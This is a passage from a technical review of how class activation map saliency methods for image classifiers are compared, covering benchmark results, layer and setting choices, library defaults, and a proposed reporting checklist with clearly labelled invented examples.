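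| Method | Change to training | First | Revised | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CAM (2016) | None | 63.8 | 61.2 | 64.5 |
| Hide-and-Seek (2017) | Hides random patches of each image | 64.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| ACoL (2018) | Erases the brightest region for a second classifier | 62.9 | 59.2 | 60.8 |
| SPG (2018) | Trains on rough object masks that the network produces | 62.7 | 59.6 | 63.6 |
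| ADL (2019) | Drops the brightest region of the feature maps at random | 63.7 | 59.9 | 62.7 |
| CutMix (2019) | Pastes patches between images and mixes their labels | 63.9 | 60.9 | 64.0 |

On the revised scores, original CAM averaged 61.2 and the five newer methods averaged 59.2 to 60.9. Hide-and-Seek and CutMix were slightly ahead of CAM on the first scores, and CutMix led by 0.2 points when the team repeated the journal evaluation with max normalisation. The tables don't report variation between random seeds, so gaps this small aren't enough to rank the methods. The safer conclusion is that none of the five reliably improved on CAM. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) goes slightly too far in concluding that CAM is still the best method when tuned properly.

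Individual results varied widely around the averages. On the revised scores for CUB, ADL beat CAM by 2.6 points with VGG but lost by 4.6 points with ResNet-50. Developers who tested only VGG could truthfully have reported an improvement. Newer methods beat CAM in 10 of the 45 combinations of method, network and dataset. Earlier papers had almost no combinations of network and dataset in common, so readers could not see this pattern.

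Part of the earlier progress in top-1 localisation may have come from better classification. In the journal version, Hide-and-Seek and ACoL raised average classification accuracy by 2.8 and 2.3 points. ADL's developers reported a top-1 localisation score of 52.4% on CUB with VGG, while Choe and colleagues, who trained for fewer epochs, got 39.2%. But the share of good boxes, ignoring the predicted class, was 75.6% in the new report, compared with 75.4% in the original. The shorter training lowered the localisation score by making the classifier worse, with little effect on the boxes.

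Earlier papers had also tuned their settings in different ways. Some picked settings by their scores on the test images, and Hide-and-Seek chose a threshold by looking at a few maps.

Giving each method 30 tries favours those with fewer settings, because 30 tries cover CAM's two settings much more thoroughly than SPG's eight. Choe and colleagues also drew from the whole feasible range of each setting instead of the range the method's developers would recommend. This keeps expert judgement out of the search, but it penalises methods that work only in a narrow range. On CUB, 43% of ACoL's training runs failed, which left far fewer than 30 useful tries. The results therefore show what a newcomer could expect from a modest search, but they are weaker evidence of what an expert could achieve with each method.

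Choe and colleagues also trained a simple localiser directly on the annotated images used for tuning. In the journal version of their paper, it averaged 72.3, against 64.5 for CAM and 50.5 for a fixed blob in the centre. Training on the annotations is probably the better choice for anyone who has a few per class and only wants to find objects. It doesn't help explain an existing classifier, because the new localiser is a different network.

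The discussion above covers six methods from 2016 to 2019 that differ in how they train the network. Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and similar methods change how the map is computed without changing the network, so the layer is usually the most important setting to match when comparing them.

### The same layer for everyone, or the best layer for each

Using one layer for every method is easy to describe and stops developers from picking a poor layer for rival methods, but it can handicap a method whose formula is meant for other layers. Tuning the layer separately for each method avoids that, but only if every method gets the same number of tries and the tuning images are separate from the test images.

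Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared their own method, SVD-Fusion CAM, with eight existing methods. They ran all eight at the deepest convolutional layer, including LayerCAM, though they acknowledged that its intended use involves shallower layers. They preferred to test the methods under identical conditions rather than find the most favourable layer for each. For SVD-Fusion CAM, however, they searched over layers, the weights for combining them and the number of patterns to keep. They used separate images for this search, so luck on the test set did not inflate the result, but they did no comparable search for the existing methods.

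A single-layer version of their own method provides a control, because it uses the same layer as the others.

| Brain scans | Layers | Pointing game | Median lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Deepest | 25.4% | 2.02 |
| LayerCAM | Deepest | 30.7% | 1.67 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, single layer | Deepest | 25.8% | 2.19 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, fused | Deepest and a finer one | 43.3% | 2.31 |

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report a 71% improvement in the pointing game over HiResCAM, which they consider the strongest existing method overall. When both methods use the same layer, the lead is less than half a percentage point and LayerCAM scores higher than both, though more than half of the advantage in lift remains. On the photographs, HiResCAM and the single-layer version also scored about the same in the pointing game, at 91.4% and 91.2%.

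The large pointing-game advantage therefore depends on the second layer, which neither LayerCAM nor HiResCAM used. Finding out whether they would have gained as much from it would require running both methods with the same two layers and tuning them on the same 744 scans.

Comparing methods at a common layer shows which formula works better at that layer, while tuning each method separately shows which one works better for a user who has annotated images and time to tune.

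The worst layer to share across methods in such a comparison is the one just before global average pooling, because single-layer SVD-Fusion CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all produce the same map there. In a standard ResNet, this layer is the output of the last block. A tie there doesn't show how the methods perform at other layers, and a clear difference suggests a bug in the code or a mismatch in the score or the layer.

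### Settings inside the method

Other kinds of saliency method have settings of their own. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much these matter on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. Their classifiers were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a version of each that resists small pixel changes. They studied seven methods:

- Gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, which score individual pixels from gradients.
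- SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.
- Sliding Patch, which covers one square of the image at a time and records the change in the class probability.
- LIME, which hides random sets of image segments.
- Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a small blurred area that removes the evidence for the class.

Changing the width of Sliding Patch's square from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 left the maps almost identical, but the localisation score for an image still varied with a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean. LIME gave a different map when only the random seed changed. Changing its number of segments moved the average insertion score about 130 times as much as changing the seed did.

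Bansal and colleagues also found that averaging over a dataset hides this sensitivity. In the same way, different random seeds can give similar averages but different maps for the same image.

These figures don't apply to class activation maps, because Bansal and colleagues tested no CAM method. They group methods that upsample a feature map, or combine gradients with feature maps, as having no settings "in principle". The formula has no settings once someone has chosen the layer, but that choice is itself a setting.

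### Rankings on other networks and datasets

Two large benchmarks from 2024 give conflicting evidence on how consistent the ranking of methods is. If the ranking stayed the same everywhere, one careful comparison would be enough.

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) built LATEC, a benchmark with 20 scores and 17 methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. They examined 7,560 combinations, using three networks and three datasets for each of three kinds of input (images, 3D scans and point clouds). They found that rankings usually carry over between datasets and networks when the kind of input stays the same, but that the ranks of CAM methods change more from one network to another. They suggest that the last layers of different networks hold different kinds of information. They recommend averaging maps from several layers, although in Wall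 and colleagues' tests of Winsor-CAM, averaging all layers made localisation worse on ResNet-50.

The methods' ranks varied more between scores than between networks. Klein and colleagues checked whether scores meant to measure the same quality agreed on a method's rank more than random ranks would. For Score-CAM and three other methods, they did in only about 27% of cases on images. Klein and colleagues chose each method's settings by eye for each dataset, so the layer is not one of the factors in the 7,560 combinations.

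Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, found much less agreement. They ranked eight methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets by removing pixels and measuring how much accuracy fell. They called two rankings strongly correlated if the rank correlation was above 0.8.

| What differs between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
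|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removing the most or the least relevant pixels first | 0 of 9 |

This is a strict standard for eight methods. If one method drops four places and the four below it each move up one, the correlation falls to 0.76, so many of these rankings may have been similar without meeting it. Klein and colleagues also summarised several scores for each method, which smooths out differences that Duan and colleagues' single test would reveal. Duan and colleagues provide little evidence about CAMs, because the only related method they included was Guided Grad-CAM, which came seventh overall.

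Training length made little difference to their rankings. With ResNet-18 on satellite and aerial images, the methods ranked in nearly the same order at epochs 100 and 150 as at epoch 200. The maps may still have changed, since every method's map can shift without altering which method scores best. Elangovan and Ting did find a reversal, but they ranked networks by the stability of their maps rather than methods.

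Changing which layers are trained can have a larger effect. In *CAMBENCH-QR*, Chakraborty, Dasgupta and Chaurasia (2025) trained networks to recognise QR codes and measured how much of each map's heat fell on the three large squares in the corners. They took every map from the last block. They trained only the final classifier in one version of ResNet-50, also retrained the last block in another, and added a penalty for heat outside the code in a third.

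| Share of heat on the corner squares | Classifier only | Last block retrained | Retrained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrad-CAM | 0.265 | 0.281 | 0.229 |
| LayerCAM | 0.161 | 0.313 | 0.176 |
| EigenGrad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.349 | 0.155 |

Retraining the last block reversed the ranking of the three methods, and adding the penalty reversed it again. The same happened on ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network. All the networks classified nearly every image correctly, so nobody would have noticed the reversals from accuracy alone.

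The reversal is specific to this score. EigenGrad-CAM, which keeps only the main pattern in the gradient-weighted feature maps, put the least heat outside the code in all three versions. The classifier also may not use the corner squares, since it might recognise a QR code by its texture. But a developer who preferred any of the three methods could have found a reasonable training procedure and score to support it.

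### How to run the comparison

A fair comparison varies the settings deliberately and shows the results for all of them.

1. Fix the trained network, the checkpoint, the input size, the test images and the class to explain.
2. List the plausible settings for each method before looking at any scores. These include the layer, the choice between logit and probability, and any weights for combining layers. Where two methods are identical by algebra, treat them as one.
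3. Divide the annotated images into a tuning set and a test set. Use the tuning set to choose each method's settings, with the same number of tries for every method.
4. Run every method at every listed setting on the test set, including the settings that tuning rejected.
5. Compare the methods image by image with a paired test.
6. Report the tuned result together with the range of differences and how often the order reverses.

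Paired tests matter because some images are easier than others for every method. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used the paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test throughout their study. On the brain scans, their fused maps had a mean IoU of 15.4%, against 14.7% for LayerCAM, but the fused map had the higher IoU on only 44% of scans, and the difference was not significant in the paired test (p = 0.87). They also applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

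In this invented example, methods A and B explain the same network on 400 test images and are evaluated with the pointing game. The plausible settings are a choice of two layers and a choice of two class scores.

| Invented results | Method A | Method B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 layer, logit | 62% | 52% | A by 10 |
| 7 × 7 layer, probability | 64% | 54% | A by 10 |
| 14 × 14 layer, logit | 51% | 63% | B by 12 |
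| 14 × 14 layer, probability | 53% | 66% | B by 13 |

Changing the layer reverses the ranking of the two methods, while the choice of class score hardly matters. A leads by 10 points at the last layer, which most papers use, and B leads by 13 at the finer layer. The developers of either method could therefore report a lead while treating both methods identically.

Suppose the settings chosen on the tuning images are the 7 × 7 layer for A and the 14 × 14 layer for B, both with the probability. The test scores are then 64% for A and 66% for B. The paired results show that this difference means little.

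| Invented results after tuning | B hits | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A hits | 210 | 46 |
| A misses | 54 | 90 |

Only the 100 images where the methods disagree can show which is better. B wins 54 of these and A wins 46. If the two were equally likely to win, a split at least this uneven would occur about 48% of the time, so the test gives no reason to prefer B.

The order reverses in two of the four rows. If A and B can use different settings, there are 16 pairings, and B leads in 10. The results range from a 12-point lead for A (64% against 52%) to a 15-point lead for B (66% against 51%). A useful report would say that A is better at the coarse layer, B is better at the fine one, and neither has a detectable advantage when each uses its best layer. It would also name the network, because another could give different results.

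Running the full grid takes little time when the methods only change how the map is computed. Four settings and 400 images require 1,600 maps per method. At the speeds Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured on a single graphics card, these would take about 24 minutes for Grad-CAM and a little over three hours for Score-CAM. Settings that change the network take far longer to test, because each one requires another training run.

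## Why settings are seldom standardised and what to report

Shared settings would make class activation maps easier to compare, but researchers haven't agreed on any. They have no correct map to tune the settings against, and the best settings vary from task to task. Software packages also have different defaults, and papers often don't report their settings.

### No correct map to calibrate against

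Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a trained chest X-ray classifier, so researchers can't check which settings produce it. They know part of the answer in a few artificial cases, such as the VGG16 network that Taimeskhanov and colleagues made unable to use the bottom of the image. Researchers can use those cases to detect a faulty weighting rule, but not to determine which layer a hospital should read in its own network.

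Evaluation scores conflict with each other, so they don't settle which settings to use. Elangovan and Ting cite work on Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, which found that results depend heavily on the choice of measure and its parameters. They also cite a survey in which 84% of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction, although the methods they name are LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients rather than CAMs.

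Without a reference, researchers tend to judge a map by how it looks. In *Ophthalmic imaging as a measure of cardiovascular and neurological health*, Julian, Dou and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compress each eye image into 256 numbers and tested which numbers were associated with disease. They used Grad-CAM to find the part of the eye that each number depended on. They chose the third convolutional layer because maps from the earliest layers seemed meaningless and those from the deepest were too coarse. When Grad-CAM gave no interpretable map, they switched to LayerCAM or a neighbouring layer and noted this in the figure legend.

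An uninterpretable map may be correct, because a number can depend on features scattered across the whole retina. Replacing maps until they make sense therefore favours simple anatomical explanations. This bias matters here because the maps support one of the paper's conclusions, that the links with heart disease involve the blood vessels and the choroid, a layer behind the retina. Replacement didn't always produce a localised pattern, and Julian and colleagues describe some numbers as poorly localised. The notes in the legends let readers give the affected maps less weight, but printing the original Grad-CAM map beside each replacement would have let them judge the change themselves.

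### Settings that don't transfer

The third layer was a reasonable choice for these networks, which had four convolutional layers for retinal scans and five for photographs. In ResNet-50, the third convolution is close to the input, so its maps would mostly show edges and textures. Always using the last layer is no safer, because its grid may be fine enough for pneumonia but too coarse for lung nodules.

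Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' four-cell rule adapts to the network and the target, but the user needs to know roughly how large the target is. Julian and colleagues couldn't know this in advance, because they were using the maps to find out what the target was.

### Different defaults in different software

The table compares Captum for PyTorch, the gradCAM function in MATLAB, and tf-keras-vis for Keras. The entries come from Captum's source code, MathWorks' *gradCAM* reference page and tf-keras-vis' *Source code for tf_keras_vis.gradcam*.

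| Default | Captum | MATLAB | tf-keras-vis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained layer | None; the user must name one | Last layer whose output still has a grid | Looks for a convolutional layer |
| Class score | The model's output for the chosen class | Output of the network's final layer | The model's output for the chosen class |
| Final ReLU | Off | Not mentioned | On |
| Upsampling | A separate step | Bicubic, nearest-neighbour or none | On |
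| Normalisation | None | Left to the user | On |

If the network ends in softmax, all three libraries compute the map from the probability, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues used the logit. tf-keras-vis recommends replacing the softmax with a linear output but doesn't do so automatically. PyTorch classifiers usually output logits and Keras classifiers usually output probabilities, so two people using the defaults can compute maps from different scores.

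The ReLU setting can change the area a map highlights. For example, if the raw values are −10, 0, 4 and 10, three cells reach a threshold of 0.5 after min-max scaling with ReLU off, but only one does with ReLU on. According to its documentation, Captum leaves ReLU off to preserve the signs, and users must switch it on to match the original method.

Interpolation methods also differ. According to Captum's documentation, the original Grad-CAM paper used bilinear interpolation, but Captum's own Guided Grad-CAM function defaults to nearest-neighbour, which leaves the map's cells visible as blocks.

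Even MATLAB's documentation doesn't make clear which layer the software uses by default. The reference page gives the default as the last layer with a grid, but another MathWorks page gives it as the last ReLU layer, or the layer that gathers the outputs of several others. These can be different layers. For example, the reference page includes a network that identifies speakers from recordings of vowels and ends with ReLU, layer normalisation and global average pooling. The first description selects the normalisation layer, while the second selects the ReLU layer before it. MathWorks warns that the automatic choice may be unsuitable. The function can return the name of the layer it used, so users can easily report it.

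Other libraries have defaults that are more likely to mislead users. MindSpore's Grad-CAM explains the input layer if the user doesn't specify one, although its documentation advises using the last convolutional layer. The pytorch-grad-cam library requires a layer, but according to its documentation, *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, it explains the highest-scoring class if the user doesn't specify a class, which is the wrong class when the image is misclassified. A paper therefore needs to report the library's name and version and every setting that affects the map.

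### What four papers state

Reporting varies across the four papers, but four is too few to show how common each omission is. The table covers the articles and their appendices, but not separate supplementary files or code.

| | Explained layer | Checkpoint | Input size | Map normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elangovan and Ting | Exact names in the appendix | Epochs 8 and 19 | 224 × 224 pixels | Min-max |
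| Julian and colleagues | Third convolutional layer, with exceptions | Not stated | 224 × 224 pixels | Not stated |
| De Beuckeleer and colleagues | Not stated | Best validation accuracy in 50 epochs | Crops 60 or 18 µm wide | Not stated |
| Abidalkareem and colleagues | Not stated | After 100 epochs; which of five training runs is not stated | 224 × 224 pixels | Not stated |

Elangovan and Ting, who measured how much maps change during training, give the most detail. They report using the "penultimate convolutional layers", but their appendix names `conv5_block32_concat` in DenseNet201, `conv5_block3_out` in ResNet50V2 and `mixed10` in InceptionV3. In the standard Keras code, these are the outputs of the last block in each network, not of the second-to-last convolution. Their positions also differ, because InceptionV3's layer feeds directly into the pooling, while the other two networks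 apply another normalisation and ReLU first.

A reader can also work out the grid sizes from the exact layer names. At 224 pixels, DenseNet201 and ResNet50V2 have 7 by 7 cells at these layers, while InceptionV3 has 5 by 5. Having about half as many cells may have helped InceptionV3's maps look stable under LayerCAM.

The checkpoints are less clear. The text and tables use epochs 8 and 19, but the example maps are labelled 9 and 18. Counting epochs from zero in one place and from one in another can't explain both differences, because it would shift both numbers in the same direction.

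The choice of example images also matters. For InceptionV3, Elangovan and Ting show a COVID-19 X-ray whose overlap between epochs was 0.949 under LayerCAM and 0.071 under Grad-CAM++. That gap is almost three times the average for the class, and they don't explain how they picked the example.

De Beuckeleer, Van De Looverbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased identification of cell identity in dense mixed neural cultures*, trained ResNet-50 to recognise cell types in microscope images. They drew the images for their Grad-CAM figures at random and published the random seed, so anyone with the same image list and code can repeat the draw. This makes cherry-picking harder but doesn't rule it out, because a researcher could try several seeds and keep the best. It is therefore safest to fix the seed before making any maps.

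However, De Beuckeleer and colleagues don't name the layer they used for the maps, which makes one of their findings hard to assess. They concluded from the maps that, given crops 18 µm wide, the network focused on structures around the nucleus. These crops are about 60 pixels wide. If the team didn't enlarge them and used ResNet-50's last layer, the map had 2 by 2 cells, too few to separate the nucleus from its surroundings. The problem doesn't arise if they used a finer layer or enlarged the crops. Their public code may show which layer they used, but the methods should name it so that readers don't have to search.

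Abidalkareem, Ibrahim and Zhuang (2026), in *Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification*, report their NumPy version and their workstation's 512 GB of memory, but not which layer they explained. They state the weighting rule, the final ReLU and that they explained the predicted class. They trained a separate set of networks for each of five divisions of the data, but don't say which set produced the maps. They call the five example images "representative" without saying how they chose them, and all five were correctly classified.

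Abidalkareem and colleagues combine five networks, but their maps come from only one of them, EfficientNet-B3, and so explain only part of the system. They state this limit and warn against treating the maps as outlines of disease, but a reader could still easily mistake the maps for explanations of the combined diagnosis.

### Proposals for journals and regulators

Elangovan and Ting want conferences and journals to require at least two methods with different mathematical foundations whenever a paper makes claims about the stability, faithfulness or trustworthiness of explanations. A paper that used only one method would have to limit its claims to that method. This would discourage researchers from publishing only the more flattering result, but two methods can still produce identical maps. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM do so at the layer just before global average pooling, so comparing them there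 could meet the requirement without adding any evidence. The requirement would work better if researchers also had to report the layer and check that the two formulas differ there.

They also propose that benchmarks penalise networks whose stability depends on the heatmap method. If $\bar S$ is a network's average stability over the methods and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between them, the proposed score is

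$$\text{Score}=\alpha\bar S-\beta\sigma^2.$$

With $\alpha=\beta=1$, Elangovan and Ting report scores of 0.736 for DenseNet201 and 0.675 for InceptionV3. Putting their published overlaps into the formula gives about 0.694 and 0.706, which reverses the order. The variances (0.00002 and 0.0045) are so small that the penalty barely changes the scores. $\beta$ would have to be about 3.5 times $\alpha$ before DenseNet201 scored higher. Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance would also rank DenseNet201 first, at 0.690 against 0.643.

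One proposal for medical devices would have manufacturers name the heatmap method in regulatory filings and validate the device again if the method changes. Otherwise, a regulator might review Grad-CAM maps while hospitals see LayerCAM maps. The proposal cites an analysis of 140 clearances by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covering 104 products, in which only 37% provided explanations and the filings specified methods inconsistently. The proposal is sensible but too narrow. A manufacturer could keep the name "Grad-CAM" while changing the layer, the class score or the threshold, and any of these changes could alter what a doctor sees. A filing should specify the whole procedure, including the software version.

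A broader framework comes from Lago, Zamzmi, Eich and Delfino's *Evaluating explainability* (2025). Elangovan and Ting describe its authors as affiliated with the FDA and cite it as a preprint, separately from the agency's formal guidance, so it shouldn't be read as an FDA requirement. By their account, it has four criteria:

- Consistency: whether explanations stay stable when the input changes slightly.
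- Plausibility: whether they match the known truth, where there is one.
- Fidelity: whether they reflect how the model works.
- Usefulness: whether they improve clinicians' performance.

The consistency test varies the image but uses only one heatmap method. Elangovan and Ting suggest varying the method too, and the same reasoning applies to the layer and the other settings.

### Disclosure instead of one fixed standard

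A journal could go further and require the same layer, score and threshold in every paper. Maps would then be easier to compare, but the standard would fail on some tasks. If it required the last layer and a 224-pixel input, researchers studying lung nodules would have to publish maps whose cells are larger than the nodules.

Disclosing settings avoids this problem because each team can choose the ones that suit its task. But a team could still try ten settings and fully describe only the best one, so it also needs to report what else it tried and how it made the choice.

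Sensitivity tests don't require a standard either. The team lists a few plausible settings in advance, repeats the analysis with each, and reports how much the result changes. If the conclusion holds with all of them, readers don't need to know which setting is best. If it changes, they know it depends on a choice nobody can yet fully justify. Agreement across settings doesn't prove the conclusion is right, because several methods can share a fault, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiment showed.

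### A reporting checklist

The example entries describe an invented study in which a ResNet-50 network detects pneumonia on chest X-rays.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Network and software | TorchVision ResNet-50; Captum, with both version numbers |
| Exact layer | `layer4[-1]`, output after the block's final ReLU |
| Grid and target size | 16 × 16 cells; the average pneumonia covers 15% of the image, or about 38 cells |
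| Class and score | "Pneumonia" on every image, whatever the prediction; logit |
| Weighting rule | Grad-CAM, one mean gradient per channel; ReLU after the sum |
| Checkpoint and training seed | Final epoch of a fixed 30; seed 1 |
| Training size | 512 × 512 pixels, reduced from 1024 × 1024 |
| Explanation size | 512 × 512 pixels, with the same preprocessing |
| Upsampling | Bilinear, to 512 × 512 pixels |
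| Normalisation | Each map divided by its own maximum after upsampling |
| Threshold | 0.4, chosen on 200 separate annotated images |
| Example images | Six drawn at random from all 500 test images with pneumonia, including misclassified ones; seed 7, fixed before making any maps |
| Alternatives tried | `layer3[-1]` with 32 × 32 cells; thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5; training seeds 2 and 3 |

Most of this fits in a supplementary table, but the figure caption should give the layer, the class and the score, because people often copy figures without the rest of the paper.

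The results for the alternatives belong beside the main result. These numbers are also invented.

| Setting changed | Mean IoU with the annotation | Mean overlap with the main map |
|---|---|---|
| None (main settings) | 0.42 | 1 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Training seed 2 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Training seed 3 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Layer `layer3[-1]` | 0.29 | 0.38 |

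The team could report that its maps locate pneumonia about equally well with any of the three thresholds or training seeds, but clearly worse at the finer layer. It should add that retraining with another seed may noticeably change an individual patient's map, because the average overlap between maps from different seeds is only about 0.56.
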